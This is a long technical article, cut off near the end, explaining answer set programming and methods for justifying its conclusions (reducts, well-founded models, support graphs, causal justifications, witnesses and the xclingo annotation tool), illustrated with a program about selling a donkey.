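# Justification trees for answer set programs: how logic-based systems explain their conclusions, and the limits of those explanations

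## Answer sets and the questions people ask about them

Answer set programming (ASP) is a method of solving problems with logic. The user writes rules that define what counts as a solution, and a program called a solver returns answer sets, which are sets of statements that fit the rules. Each answer set represents one solution. *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (Fandinno and Schulz, 2018) describes a case at the seaport of Gioia Tauro in which the rules cover team requirements and shift constraints, the facts list the available employees, and the solver infers possible teams. An employee may want to know why she was put in one team and not another, but the output doesn't explain this.

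In 1988, Gelfond and Lifschitz proposed a meaning for negation in logic programs in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*. They called the sets they defined stable models, which later also became known as answer sets. Others had reached the idea independently, including Kit Fine, whose "felicitous models" open Lifschitz's history of the field, *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming*. Lifschitz introduced the term "answer set programming" in 1999, according to *A Logic-Based Framework Leveraging Neural Networks* (2019). Research on explaining answer sets took shape in the 2000s, though the notion of a justification for a logic program's conclusions goes back to work by Shapiro in 1983. Fandinno and Schulz surveyed this research, and Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur later surveyed it in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026), arranging the methods by the question a user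 might ask.

### A program about a donkey

Eiter and colleagues imagine the manager of the Bremen Town Musicians, the animal band of the Grimms' tale, deciding what to do with a donkey. The manager's program has five lines:

```
1   sold(D)     :- donkey(D), old(D), not musician(D).
2   musician(D) :- donkey(D), not sold(D).
3   old(D)      :- donkey(D), age(D,A), A > 10.
4   donkey(d).
5   age(d,25).
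```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The head of a rule is to the left of `:-` and the body is to the right. An expression such as `sold(d)` is an atom, a basic statement that is true or false. Lines 4 and 5 are facts, which have no body and hold unconditionally. Capital letters are variables, so line 3 covers any donkey whose age exceeds 10. Under these rules, the manager sells an old donkey unless it is a musician, and a donkey is a musician unless the manager sells it.

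The word `not` in lines 1 and 2 is default negation. `not musician(d)` holds when `musician(d)` is absent from the answer set, that is, when the rules give no derivation of it. ASP also has classical negation, written with a minus sign, as in the fact `-sold(d).` This is an explicit statement that the manager does not sell the donkey, and it needs a rule or fact of its own. Potassco, the project behind the widely used solver clingo, treats `-sold(d)` like any other atom, except that clingo adds a hidden condition to keep it from appearing together with `sold(d)`. The second negation arrived in 1991, when Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, argued that logic programs had no direct way of dealing with incomplete information. No line of the donkey program has `-sold(d)` as its head. So even in a solution where the donkey plays music,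 `not sold(d)` holds and `-sold(d)` does not. A programmer who wants the step from one to the other has to write it in: `-sold(D) :- donkey(D), not sold(D).`

Three more constructs matter later. A constraint is a rule without a head, such as `:- sold(D), not old(D).` It derives nothing and rules out every candidate solution in which its body holds. This one rules out any solution in which the manager sells a donkey that is not old. A choice rule puts its head in braces to make it optional. For example, `{ fly(X) } :- bird(X).`, from Potassco's *Basics*, a chapter of the clingo guide, lets each bird fly or not fly. A disjunctive rule offers alternatives in its head, as in `sold(D) ; musician(D) :- donkey(D).` At least one alternative must hold, and usually only one does, because answer sets contain no more than the rules require. More than one can hold when other rules make one alternative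 follow from another. For example, the only answer set of "a or b", "a if b" and "b if a" contains both a and b.

Eiter and colleagues rewrite the donkey program by replacing lines 1 and 2 with the disjunctive rule and the constraint just quoted. For a donkey of 25, both versions have the same solutions, but the reasons for the sale differ. In the five-line program, old age is a premise of the sale. In the rewritten one, the rule that yields `sold(d)` requires only a donkey, and age comes in through a constraint that rules out selling a young one. Tracing `sold(d)` back through the rule that produced it therefore leads to the donkey's age only in the five-line program, so a reason of this sort always depends on how the programmer wrote the problem down.

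Before solving, software replaces the variables with constants. This step, called grounding, turns line 2, for instance, into `musician(d) :- donkey(d), not sold(d).` Eiter and colleagues take d and 25 as the constants of the program, so in theory line 2 also has an instance about a donkey named 25. That instance has no effect because nothing derives `donkey(25)`.

### The reduct

An answer set has to satisfy the rules, and every atom in it has to be derivable from them without circular support. Default negation makes the second demand awkward to state, since whether a rule can derive anything may depend on what is absent from the very set under test. Gelfond and Lifschitz solved this by testing one candidate set at a time. Take the ground program and a candidate, and then:

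1. Delete every rule whose body contains `not a` for some atom a in the candidate.
2. Strip the remaining `not` expressions from the rules that are left. The result, a program without default negation, is the reduct.
3. Find the smallest set of atoms that satisfies the reduct, by starting from the facts and applying rules until nothing new appears.
4. Compare. If this set is the candidate, the candidate is an answer set.

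(With disjunctive heads there can be several minimal sets, and the candidate must be one of them.)

Try the candidate {donkey(d), age(d,25), old(d), sold(d)}. Line 2 contains `not sold(d)`, and `sold(d)` is in the candidate, so line 2 goes. Line 1 contains `not musician(d)`, and `musician(d)` is not in the candidate, so line 1 stays and loses its negative part:

```
sold(d) :- donkey(d), old(d).
old(d)  :- donkey(d), age(d,25), 25 > 10.
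donkey(d).
age(d,25).
```

The two facts give `old(d)`, which together with `donkey(d)` gives `sold(d)`. Nothing else follows. The derivation produces exactly the candidate set, so the candidate is an answer set.

The facts and `old(d)` follow from the reduct for every candidate, because deriving them doesn't depend on negation, while atoms such as `sold(25)` never follow. That leaves four candidates to test, which differ only in what happens to the donkey.

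| Candidate contains, besides donkey(d), age(d,25) and old(d) | Of lines 1 and 2, the reduct keeps | The reduct yields, in addition | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sold(d) | line 1 | sold(d) | yes |
| musician(d) | line 2 | musician(d) | yes |
| both | neither | neither | no |
| neither | both | both | no |

The candidate with both atoms violates no rule, since line 1 does not apply when the donkey is a musician and line 2 does not apply when the manager has sold it. The candidate is therefore a model of the program in ordinary logic. It fails as an answer set because, once both atoms are assumed true, no remaining rule can derive either of them. The candidate with neither atom fails because both rules apply and each derives an atom that the candidate lacks.

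Taking the smallest set in step 3 also rules out circular support. Potassco's example is the pair of rules `a :- b.` and `b :- a.` The set {a, b} satisfies both rules, but a and b support only each other. The smallest set that satisfies both rules is the empty set, so the answer set is empty.

Gelfond and Lifschitz described a stable model intuitively as a set of beliefs that a rational agent could hold, given the program as premises. If the agent believes the donkey is a musician, a rule that applies only if the donkey is not a musician is useless and can be removed. The beliefs are stable if the same beliefs follow from the simplified premises.

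The current language standard, *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (Calimeri, Faber and colleagues, 2019), defines the test slightly differently. Its reduct keeps only the ground rules whose entire body is true in the candidate. For programs like this one, the answer sets are the same, and the reduct is easier to use in an explanation because every remaining rule applies.

### What holds without guessing

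Some of the donkey's properties are the same in every answer set, and others vary between answer sets. The well-founded model, which Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf published in the same year as stable models, makes a similar distinction by sorting atoms into true, false and undefined.

Fandinno and Schulz define it through the reduct. Write Γ(M) for the smallest set that satisfies the reduct relative to M; an answer set is then a set with Γ(M) = M. A larger M deletes more rules, so the larger M is, the smaller Γ(M) tends to be. Applying Γ again and again, starting from the empty set, therefore swings between estimates that are too generous and estimates that are too strict:

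- Γ of the empty set deletes nothing and yields donkey(d), age(d,25), old(d), sold(d) and musician(d).
- Γ of those five atoms deletes lines 1 and 2 and yields donkey(d), age(d,25) and old(d).
- Γ of those three atoms yields the same five again, and from here on the process alternates.

Atoms in the smaller set are true in the well-founded model, and atoms outside the larger set, such as `sold(25)`, are false. The two atoms in the larger set but not the smaller, `sold(d)` and `musician(d)`, are undefined. The program determines the donkey's age group without a guess, but not whether the donkey is sold or becomes a musician.

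An atom that is true in the well-founded model belongs to every answer set, and one that is false belongs to none. The converse does not hold. Suppose the manager bars musicians over 21, a constraint that Eiter and colleagues add in a later example:

```
:- musician(D), age(D,A), A > 21.
```

The musician solution disappears, and `sold(d)` is now in the only answer set. To compute the well-founded model, we can rewrite the constraint as a rule with a head, as the clingo guide does: `fail :- musician(D), age(D,A), A > 21, not fail.` If the donkey is a musician of 25, this rule derives `fail` exactly when `fail` is absent, so no set containing that musician can be stable. Applying Γ repeatedly to the new program alternates between the same two sets as before, except that the larger one now also contains `fail`. `sold(d)` therefore stays undefined, even though it is in the only answer set. The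 well-founded model is a cautious approximation, and it can leave an atom undefined even when that atom has only one possible value.

### Why the output carries no reasons

For the five-line program, clingo prints the atoms of one answer set, something like `donkey(d) age(d,25) old(d) sold(d)`, and stops there by default. The musician appears only if the user asks for more answer sets. The printed line doesn't show which rule produced each atom, or that a second answer set exists.

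Part of the explanation lies in how the software divides the work. Potassco built clingo from a grounder, gringo, and a solver, clasp. *How to build your own ASP-based system?!* (2020) describes the intermediate format in which gringo passes on the ground rules, line by line, and which allows other solvers to take clasp's place. On the way, gringo simplifies. It removes from the bodies of rules whatever it already knows to be a fact, as the clingo guide shows with its birds. Applied to the donkey, this leaves very little:

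```
donkey(d).   age(d,25).   old(d).
sold(d)     :- not musician(d).
musician(d) :- not sold(d).
```

The age limit and the condition that the donkey be old are gone. Both have already been applied, so the search for answer sets no longer needs them, but an explanation for the manager would have to restore them.

The solver's search does not supply reasons either. According to Potassco, clasp relies on conflict-driven nogood learning, a technique from programs that test whether logical formulas can be satisfied. Roughly, the solver fixes the truth value of an atom and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of values that caused it so as not to try that combination again. For the donkey, one guess is enough. If clasp first sets `musician(d)` to false, `sold(d)` follows; if it first sets `sold(d)` to true, it finds `musician(d)` false. The output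 is the same either way. A log of these steps would describe how the solver reached its answer, which depends on its heuristics, but the manager asked about the donkey. Fandinno and Schulz note that, given a guess-and-check procedure, the natural reply to the question of why an answer set is a solution is "because it fulfils the requirements of an answer set".

One part of the question has no better answer. The two rules left after simplification have the same form as an example in the 1988 paper, "p if not q" and "q if not p". Gelfond and Lifschitz remarked that the example's symmetry makes it hardly possible to prefer one of its two stable models in a reasonable way, and they set such programs aside because their semantics was meant for programs with exactly one stable model. Later practice instead took several answer sets to mean several solutions, but the symmetry remains. Nothing in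 the manager's program favours selling the donkey over keeping it in the band, so any reason a system gave for preferring one would be made up.

### Four questions

A person looking at an answer set can ask "why?" in several senses, and the tools in the following sections address different ones.

**Why is this atom in the answer set?** To explain an atom, it is enough to give one rule that derives it and reasons for that rule's premises. Line 1 derives `sold(d)` because `d` is a donkey, is old (it is 25), and is not a musician. It is not a musician because line 2 does not apply, and line 2 does not apply because the manager has sold the donkey. This explanation is circular. The definition of answer sets forbids circular derivations but permits this circle because it runs through default negation. Every explanation method therefore needs a way to choose where to cut such a circle.

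**Why is this atom absent?** The explanation must show that every rule that could have produced the atom fails. Only line 2 could produce `musician(d)`, and it fails because `sold(d)` is present. If the donkey were five years old, `sold(d)` would be absent instead, because line 1 would lack its premise `old(d)`. That case involves no guess, and the well-founded model already makes `sold(d)` false.

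**Why is this atom in every answer set, or in none?** Eiter and colleagues call explanations of one given answer set local and those of a program's general behaviour global. The ban on musicians over 21 illustrates the difference. `sold(d)` is inevitable with the ban but only one of two possibilities without it. Yet the derivation of `sold(d)` from line 1 is identical in both cases, because a constraint derives nothing and so never appears in a derivation. Someone who reads only the local explanation therefore cannot tell whether the manager had a choice. One way to answer the global question is to add the constraint `:- sold(d).`, which leaves no answer sets exactly when `sold(d)` is in every answer set of the original program. To show that an atom is in no answer set, one adds `:- not` followed by the atom and checks that no answer sets remain.

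**Why is there no answer set?** If we keep the ban and add two more lines from Eiter and colleagues, the fact `canSing(d).` and the constraint `:- not musician(D), canSing(D).`, the program has no answer set. The donkey must be a musician because it can sing, but the ban rules this out because it is 25. Without an answer set, there are no atoms to trace back to rules. An explanation can instead point to rules that cannot hold together, here the two constraints combined with the facts about the donkey's singing and age. Dropping either constraint restores a solution. The person asking is often the programmer, who expected a solution and suspects a mistake, and much of the work on this question is called debugging.

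Queries about all answer sets can also mislead when a program has none. Under the standard of Calimeri and colleagues, a query about an atom is true if the atom is in every answer set, so every query is true when there are no answer sets. The contradictory program therefore returns "true" for both `sold(d)` and `musician(d)`, and a user who has not checked that an answer set exists could take either result as a finding about the donkey.

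Eiter and colleagues list eight questions, including why one atom holds instead of another, why the solver reports a solution as the best, and why a program has so many or so few answer sets. Most available tools start with the simplest request, a reason for one atom in one answer set.

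## Why an atom is true: derivations as graphs of rules

The reasons for `sold(d)` lead from line 1 to line 3 and end at the facts in lines 4 and 5. *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (Cabalar and Muñiz, 2024) precisely defines this way of tracing an atom back to the facts. The tool xclingo is based on that definition.

### Support graphs

The definition starts from a ground program in which every rule has its own label, and from a set of atoms I that satisfies all the rules. For the donkey, the line numbers can serve as labels, since only one instance of each line matters. A support graph has one node for each atom in I and attaches one rule label to each node, under two conditions:

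- No label occurs twice. A rule can therefore produce only one atom, even if its head offers several alternatives.
- The rule attached to an atom p has p in its head and a body that is true in I. The arrows entering p come from exactly the atoms that this body requires to be true, which are the rule's positive premises.

Cabalar and Muñiz call a support graph without cycles an explanation of I, and they call I a justified model if it has at least one explanation.

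In the answer set where the manager sells the donkey, each of the four atoms is the head of only one rule with a true body. The labels are therefore forced, and they in turn determine the arrows:

```
donkey(d)   [4]
age(d,25)   [5]
old(d)      [3]   <-  donkey(d), age(d,25)
sold(d)     [1]   <-  donkey(d), old(d)
```

Line 1 also requires `not musician(d)`. This condition must be true in I for line 1 to support `sold(d)`, but it has no node or arrow because support graphs include only positive premises. They therefore leave out the circle between `sold(d)` and `musician(d)`. The other answer set has a similar explanation, in which line 2 derives `musician(d)` from `donkey(d)`. Neither graph shows that the other answer set exists.

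Choice rules get no special mark in the graph either. Cabalar and Muñiz treat `{ fly(X) } :- bird(X).` as an ordinary rule with the extra condition `not not fly(X)`, which is true whenever the bird flies. That condition gets no arrow, so the graph connects the `fly` atom to the `bird` atom, just as it would if every bird had to fly.

To obtain the reason for a single atom, start at its node and follow the arrows backwards. Written out as a tree, the proof of the sale is:

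```
sold(d)            line 1
|- donkey(d)       line 4
`- old(d)          line 3
   |- donkey(d)    line 4
   `- age(d,25)    line 5
```

The atom `donkey(d)` occurs twice in the tree but has only one node in the graph, so both occurrences must have the same proof. Suppose the program contains this fact twice, under different labels, because two registers list d as a donkey. Someone deriving `sold(d)` step by step could use either register at each occurrence, so there are four derivations. Only the two that use the same register both times come from an explanation.

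### Which sets of atoms have an explanation

Cabalar and Muñiz prove that every answer set has an explanation, and their proof shows how to build one. The construction starts with the reduct and no atoms. Each step takes a rule whose premises are already there but whose head is not yet satisfied, chooses an atom from its head that belongs to the answer set, and adds that atom with the rule's label and arrows from its premises. For the sale, one possible order is lines 4, 5, 3 and 1.

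The resulting graph has no cycles because every arrow runs from an earlier atom to a later one. No label appears twice, because the process uses only unsatisfied rules and a rule stays satisfied once it has produced an atom. The process also cannot stop before it has collected every atom in the answer set. If it did, the atoms collected so far would form a smaller set that satisfies the reduct, which is impossible because an answer set is a minimal set that satisfies it.

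The second result is that in programs without disjunction, only answer sets have explanations. Apart from any constraints, the reduct of such a program consists of plain "if" rules. Each proof tree uses these rules to derive its atom from the facts, so the atom belongs to the smallest set that satisfies the reduct. If every atom in I has a proof tree, I is no larger than that set, and it cannot be smaller because it satisfies the reduct. Anyone with an explanation can therefore confirm that I is an answer set by checking that I violates no rule (including the constraints, which never appear in the graph) and that the graph meets the conditions.

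The circular pair of rules "p if q" and "q if p" shows why the graph must not contain cycles. In the set {p, q}, each atom has a rule with a true body, but the only possible support graph has an arrow from p to q and another back, so {p, q} has no explanation. The only answer set is the empty set, whose explanation is the empty graph. *Comparing Non-minimal Semantics for Disjunction in Answer Set Programming* (Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter example, "p if p", in which the arrow runs from p to itself.

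If we allowed cycles, programs without disjunction would have different solutions, namely the models of Clark's completion. This 1978 reading of logic programs makes an atom true exactly when some rule for it has a true body, so it accepts {p, q}.

The second result does not hold for programs with disjunction. Cabalar and Muñiz show this with a program of two rules, "a or b" (rule 1) and "a or c" (rule 2). Five sets of atoms satisfy both rules.

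| Set | Explanations | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | rule 1 produces a; or rule 2 produces a | yes |
| {b, c} | rule 1 produces b, rule 2 produces c | yes |
| {a, b} | rule 1 produces b, rule 2 produces a | no |
| {a, c} | rule 1 produces a, rule 2 produces c | no |
| {a, b, c} | none, as three atoms would need three rules | no |

The set {a, b} is not an answer set because {a} already satisfies both rules. The explanation for {a, b} still meets every condition of the definition, which requires a rule that can produce each atom but doesn't require that the rule would be unsatisfied without that atom. Once rule 2 has produced a, rule 1 is satisfied without b.

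The same thing can happen in the donkey example. If we add the fact `musician(d).` to the version of the program with the disjunctive rule `sold(D) ; musician(D) :- donkey(D).`, the fact already satisfies the rule for `d`, so the only answer set does not contain `sold(d)`. But the larger set that does contain it has an acyclic support graph, in which the new fact produces `musician(d)` and the disjunctive rule produces `sold(d)`. A manager who saw only this graph could mistake the sale for a result of the program. This doesn't happen if a tool explains only sets that a solver has returned as answer sets. The solver then establishes that the set is an answer set, and the graph adds the reasons for its atoms.

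The graph does not check minimality, the requirement that no smaller set would do. Aguado and colleagues studied what happens without this requirement, when all justified models count as solutions. They proved that the result coincides with two other proposals (one of them in slightly relaxed form), both of which treat "a or b" as a free choice between a and b. Under this reading, some programs without answer sets gain a solution. For example, the rules "a or b", "a" and "b if not b" have no answer set, but {a, b} is a justified model, with a from the second rule and b from the first. Deciding whether a solution exists also becomes easier. The problem is NP-complete for justified models, as it is for answer sets of programs without disjunction, but it is one level higher in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes for answer sets of disjunctive programs.

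### One answer set, many explanations

Each answer set of the donkey program has exactly one explanation, because at most one rule could produce each of its atoms. When atoms have several such rules, the number of explanations can grow very fast, even if the program has only one answer set. Cabalar and Muñiz illustrate this with a chain of firing squads, adapted from an example by Judea Pearl. A captain and two riflemen, A and B, stand on each of n hills. Both riflemen fire when their captain gives the signal, and the captain on the next hill gives the signal on hearing a shot. The prisoner is on the last hill, and `signal(n)` stands for the prisoner's death.

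```
s:      signal(0).
a(i):   fireA(i)    :- signal(i).
b(i):   fireB(i)    :- signal(i).
a'(i):  signal(i+1) :- fireA(i).
b'(i):  signal(i+1) :- fireB(i).
```

Here i runs from 0 to n−1. The program contains no negation and no choice, and its only answer set makes all 3n+1 atoms true, meaning that everyone fires, every captain signals and the prisoner dies. But each signal after the first has two possible sources, the shot from A or the shot from B, and an explanation includes only one of them. Each source can be selected independently, so there are 2^n explanations. With ten hills, the answer set has 31 atoms and 1,024 explanations. With twenty hills, there are more than a million explanations.

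All of these explanations are correct, but each leaves something out. An explanation that traces every signal to rifleman A contains the shots from B, since those atoms are true too, but no arrow leads from them to the next signal. If one of the A riflemen had held his fire, the shot from B on the same hill would have been enough, but a reader could easily conclude that the prisoner would have lived.

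Generating every explanation does not solve the problem, because there are too many to read and they take too long to compute. *Explanation Graphs for Stable Models of Labelled Logic Programs* (Cabalar and Muñiz, 2023), an earlier workshop version of the same work, reports that the first xclingo always computed all derivations. For some programs, the first answer set appeared instantly but took several minutes to explain. The newer approach treats each explanation as one solution to a separate problem, so the user can ask for one, several or all.

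### Causal justifications: all derivations of one atom

An older approach keeps the alternatives. Cabalar, Fandinno and Fink (2014), in *Causal Graph Justifications of Logic Programs*, replaced the truth value of each atom with an algebraic expression made of rule labels. Three operations connect the labels:

- The sum x + y stands for alternative causes, each of which is enough.
- The product x * y stands for joint causes, which act together.
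- The application x · y stands for order: the program applies rule y to what x has produced. Unlike the other two, it does not allow x and y to change places.

*An Algebra of Causal Chains* (2013), an earlier statement of the idea, gives a short example that uses all three operations. The atom `fwd` has the value (p * s) · a + w · b. It holds because p and s together allow rule a to apply, and independently because w allows rule b to apply.

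To find the value of an atom, take each rule that has it as head, multiply the values of the rule's positive premises, and apply the rule's label to the product. Then add up the results for all the rules. A false atom has the value 0, which stands for the absence of any cause. With r1, r3, r4 and r5 as labels for the lines of the donkey program, and with the application binding more tightly than the product, this gives:

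```
old(d):    (r4 * r5) · r3
sold(d):   (r4 * (r4 * r5) · r3) · r1   =   (r4 * r5) · r3 · r1
```

The second line becomes shorter because, in the algebra, multiplying a chain by one of its own links changes nothing. The fact r4 (d is a donkey) is a direct premise of line 1, but it is also a link in the chain that leads to `old(d)`, so its separate mention disappears. *Justifications for Programs with Disjunctive and Causal-choice Rules* (Cabalar and Fandinno, 2016) does the same with graphs, counting every indirect connection as a connection and omitting from the drawing those that follow from others. The drawing for the donkey therefore has no arrow from line 4 to line 1, although the support graph has one from `donkey(d)` to `sold(d)`. The manager is unlikely to need the missing arrow, but a programmer who wants to check the premises of line 1 might.

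The word "causal" comes from philosophy, where David Lewis described a causal chain as a series of events in which each depends on the one before. A path through one of these graphs can look like such a chain. In an example from Fandinno and Schulz, Suzy pulls a trigger, the gunpowder explodes, the bullet leaves the gun and hits Billy, and Billy bleeds to death. The rules of that program describe causes, but line 3 of the donkey program defines "old", and an age of 25 does not cause a donkey to be old in the way that a bullet causes a wound. The algebra records the order in which rules apply and handles both programs alike, so whether a graph describes causes depends on what the rules are about.

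The firing squads show how the two approaches differ. The value of `signal(1)` is

```
s · a(0) · a'(0)  +  s · b(0) · b'(0)
```

and the number of terms doubles on every hill, to 16 for `signal(4)`, 256 for `signal(8)` and 1,024 for `signal(10)`. The expression can be kept short by not multiplying it out. The value of `signal(10)` is then s followed by ten brackets, each holding a sum of two alternatives, and this compact form makes it obvious that either rifleman on a hill would have been enough. Not every program has such a regular structure, though, and a reader who wants the individual causes still has to multiply.

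Cabalar and Muñiz call causal graphs "atom oriented" and their own approach model oriented. A causal value contains all the derivations of one atom, except those that merely add redundant steps to another. It does not show which derivation of `signal(4)` goes with which derivation of `signal(8)`. A support graph contains one derivation of each atom, and its derivation of `signal(4)` is part of its derivation of `signal(8)`, so the whole answer set has a single consistent explanation. Which approach is better depends on the purpose. A court deciding whether one rifleman's shot made a difference needs the alternative derivations, whereas someone tracing how the signal travelled from the first hill to the last needs only one. Cabalar and Muñiz expect a formal relation between the two approaches but have not proved one.

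The causal approach also rules out the unwanted solution in which the donkey is sold although it is already in the band. Fandinno and Schulz discuss a program of the same form, with the rule "heads or tails" and the fact "heads". Comparing causal values only atom by atom would allow a solution in which the coin shows both. The definition for disjunctive programs therefore also compares the sets of true atoms, and it discards this solution because "heads" alone satisfies the program. As a result, causal justifications for disjunctive programs exist only for answer sets.

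### Do causal justifications explain false atoms?

The original version of causal justifications does not explain false atoms. It gives them only the value 0, and `not musician(d)` holds by default without contributing to the value of `sold(d)`. Eiter and colleagues nevertheless list causal justifications among the methods that explain both true and false atoms.

It is partly true of an extension that Cabalar and Fandinno (2016), in *Enablers and Inhibitors in Causal Justifications of Logic Programs*, proposed. The extension adds a negation sign, ~, for conditions that stop a rule from applying or make it possible for the rule to apply. Fandinno and Schulz explain it with a case about James Bond. Someone has put a drug in his drink that paralyses him unless he has had an antidote that day, and he receives the antidote every day except on holidays:

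```
r1:  paralysed :- drug, not antidote.
r2:  antidote  :- not holiday.
     drug.
```

On a working day Bond is not paralysed, and the original method assigns `paralysed` the value 0. The extended value is (~r2 * drug) · r1, meaning the drug would have caused the paralysis through rule r1 if not for rule r2, which is an inhibitor. On a holiday Bond is paralysed, and the value gains a second term, (~~holiday * drug) · r1. The double negation marks the holiday as an enabler, because it removed the obstacle to the paralysis but did not produce it.

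On a working day, the negative statement `not paralysed` also has a value, ~r2 + ~drug + ~r1. The first term is the actual reason, the antidote rule. The other two are hypothetical. Bond would also not have been paralysed without the drug or without rule r1.

The extension works only for programs without disjunction, as the survey's table also indicates. Its values for negative statements do not preserve the order in which rules apply. If an answer set depends on a guess, as both answer sets in the donkey example do, some atoms may first have to be assumed false.

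The extension also cannot explain why an atom is false when the atom has no derivation to block. Fandinno and Schulz mention the program whose only rule is "p if q", where p is false and has no justification. The same problem arises with the five-year-old donkey. No rule can supply the premise `old(d)`, so the value of `sold(d)` is 0 in the extended version as well. The method therefore cannot explain why the manager keeps a young donkey, although it can explain why Bond is not paralysed.

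### Witnesses: proofs that need no arbitrary choice

Disjunction can make a support graph include an arbitrary choice. Take the rules "a or b" (rule 1), "a if b" (rule 2) and "b if a" (rule 3), whose only answer set is {a, b}. This answer set has two explanations. In one, rule 1 produces a, and rule 3 derives b from it. In the other, rule 1 produces b, and rule 2 derives a from it. Causal justifications split into the same two versions. Each explanation specifies which atom the disjunction produced, but the rules give no reason to prefer either.

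Wang, Eiter and colleagues (2022), in *Witnesses for Answer Sets of Logic Programs*, point out that this claim is unnecessary, because a and b both follow from the three rules by ordinary logic. They use resolution, a proof step that combines two statements and eliminates an atom that is positive in one and negated in the other. Rule 2 is equivalent to "a or not b". Combined with rule 1, "a or b", it yields a, because rule 2 gives a if b is true and rule 1 gives a if b is false. Rule 3 then gives b. A support graph cannot represent this proof because it attaches only one rule to each atom, and the proof of a needs two.

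A witness arranges such proofs in steps. In its most detailed form, it is a list in which each step pairs one atom with a set of rules sufficient to prove it from the atoms before it. In the example, the list is a with rules 1 and 2, then b with rule 3. It could also begin with b and rules 1 and 3. The order affects only the presentation, because every step is a valid proof whichever atom comes first.

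These proofs start from a modified reduct. After the usual steps, Wang and colleagues also replace every atom outside the candidate set with "false". They show that a set is an answer set exactly when it is the least set that satisfies the result. This condition excludes the sets wrongly accepted by support graphs. For "a or b" and "a or c" with the candidate {a, b}, c becomes false and the second rule reduces to a. The least set that satisfies "a or b" and a is {a}, so {a, b} is not an answer set, and b has no proof.

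The same replacement handles any guess in the answer set. In the disjunctive donkey program, `musician(d)` is false in the solution with the sale, so the disjunctive rule reduces to "sold if donkey" and the sale follows with certainty. The proof assumes that the donkey is not a musician, which no rule of the program determines. Resolution removes the arbitrary choice when the atom follows whichever alternative holds, as in the example with a and b, but it cannot give the manager a reason for preferring the sale to the band.

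For programs without disjunction, witnesses add little. Each atom needs only one rule, and a witness for the five-line donkey program lists lines 4, 5, 3 and 1, just as the support graph does. Computing witnesses is fast for these programs and for disjunctive ones in which the alternatives in a head do not depend on each other in a circle, but it is intractable for disjunctive programs in general. Wang and colleagues tested their algorithms on benchmarks from answer set programming and from competitions for logical satisfiability, and on random and handcrafted problems. They very often found minimal witnesses within their limits on computing resources, and in most cases a step involved only one rule, which makes the proof easy to read.

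*Witnesses for Answer Sets of Basic Logic Programs* (2025) extends the method to programs with aggregates, which are conditions on a count or a sum, such as "more than one donkey is a musician". Researchers disagree about what counts as an answer set of these programs, and some definitions allow sets whose atoms support each other in a circle. The paper uses a stricter definition that excludes such sets, and proves that every atom in an answer set under this definition has a resolution proof. The well-known solvers use a more permissive definition, so the guarantee does not cover every answer set they return for programs with aggregates.

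## Annotated programs and the xclingo tool

A support graph consists of atoms and rule numbers, which mean little to the manager asking about the donkey. xclingo, a tool built on the solver clingo, computes these graphs and prints them as sentences. The programmer writes these sentences in the program as annotations, on lines that begin with `%!`. The solver treats everything after a `%` as a comment, so the annotations don't change the program's answer sets.

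### Labels in comment lines

Muñiz Castro (2024), in *Generating Commonsense Explanations with Answer Set Programming*, describes the tool and its five kinds of annotation. Three of them are enough for the donkey:

```
%!trace_rule {"The manager sells %", D}.
sold(D)     :- donkey(D), old(D), not musician(D).
%!trace_rule {"% joins the band", D}.
musician(D) :- donkey(D), not sold(D).
old(D)      :- donkey(D), age(D,A), A > 10.
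donkey(d).
age(d,25).
```

%!trace {age(D,A), "% is % years old", D, A} :- age(D,A).
%!show_trace {sold(D)}.
%!show_trace {musician(D)}.
```

A `trace_rule` annotation attaches a text to the rule directly below it. A `trace` annotation attaches a text to every atom that meets the condition after `:-`, whichever rule produced the atom. xclingo replaces the `%` signs in the quoted text with the values of the variables listed after it. A `show_trace` annotation selects the atoms to explain.

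The command `xclingo -n 0 0 donkey.lp` asks for all answer sets and all explanations of each. (The first number limits the answer sets, the second limits the explanations, and 0 means no limit.) For the answer set with the sale, the output contains this tree, in which each indentation stands for "because":

```
*
|__"The manager sells d"
| |__"d is 25 years old"
```

For the other answer set, the explanation contains only "d joins the band", because that rule's only positive premise, `donkey(d)`, has no label. A user who leaves out the two numbers gets one answer set and one explanation, according to the tool's README file, which Ecosyste.ms' *xclingo* (2021) reproduces.

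A badly chosen annotation can make the printed explanation wrong even when the underlying graph is correct. In an example from Muñiz Castro, Gabriel drove drunk and resisted authority, and either offence is enough for punishment. The answer set has two explanations, one for each offence. If each rule has its own `trace_rule` text, each explanation names the right offence. If the programmer instead uses `trace` to attach both texts to the atom `punish(gabriel)`, both explanations print "gabriel drove drunk" and "gabriel resisted authority", even the one whose graph contains only the resistance.

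The advantage of `trace` is that its annotations can go in a separate file, whereas a `trace_rule` annotation has to stay above its rule. A programmer can keep several sets of `trace` texts for different readers or in different languages and load the one they need.

The documentation is inconsistent about the syntax. The README still uses the form from the first version of the tool, while the thesis puts the atoms inside the braces, so users have to check which form their installed copy accepts.

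| Purpose | README | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Label a rule | `%!trace_rule {"Text %", D}` | `%!trace_rule {"Text %", D}.` |
| Label atoms | `%!trace {"Text %", D} age(D,A) : A > 10.` | `%!trace {age(D,A), "Text %", D} :- age(D,A), A > 10.` |
| Choose what to explain | `%!show_trace sold(D).` | `%!show_trace {sold(D)}.` |
| Mute atoms | `%!mute old(D).` | `%!mute {old(D)}.` |
| Mute the body of a rule | not listed | `%!mute_body.` |

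For debugging, the option `--auto-tracing=all` labels every atom with its own name, so the tree for the sale contains every step of the derivation, as the support graph does.

### A second program whose answer sets are explanations

xclingo works in two rounds. In the first, clingo solves the original program and returns an answer set. In the second, xclingo writes a new program about the old one and has clingo solve that too. Each answer set of the second program is one explanation of the answer set from the first round.

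Cabalar and Muñiz give a simplified version of the second program. It has four predicates:

- `as(A)` means that atom A is in the answer set from the first round.
- `sup(L)` means that the body of rule L is true in that answer set.
- `f(L,A)` means that rule L has "fired" for atom A, so the explanation uses L to produce A.
- `f(A)` means that some rule has fired for A.

For the sale, the second program starts from the facts `as(donkey(d))`, `as(age(d,25))`, `as(old(d))` and `as(sold(d))`. Line 1 of the donkey program turns into two rules:

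```
sup(1) :- as(donkey(d)), as(old(d)), as(sold(d)), not as(musician(d)).
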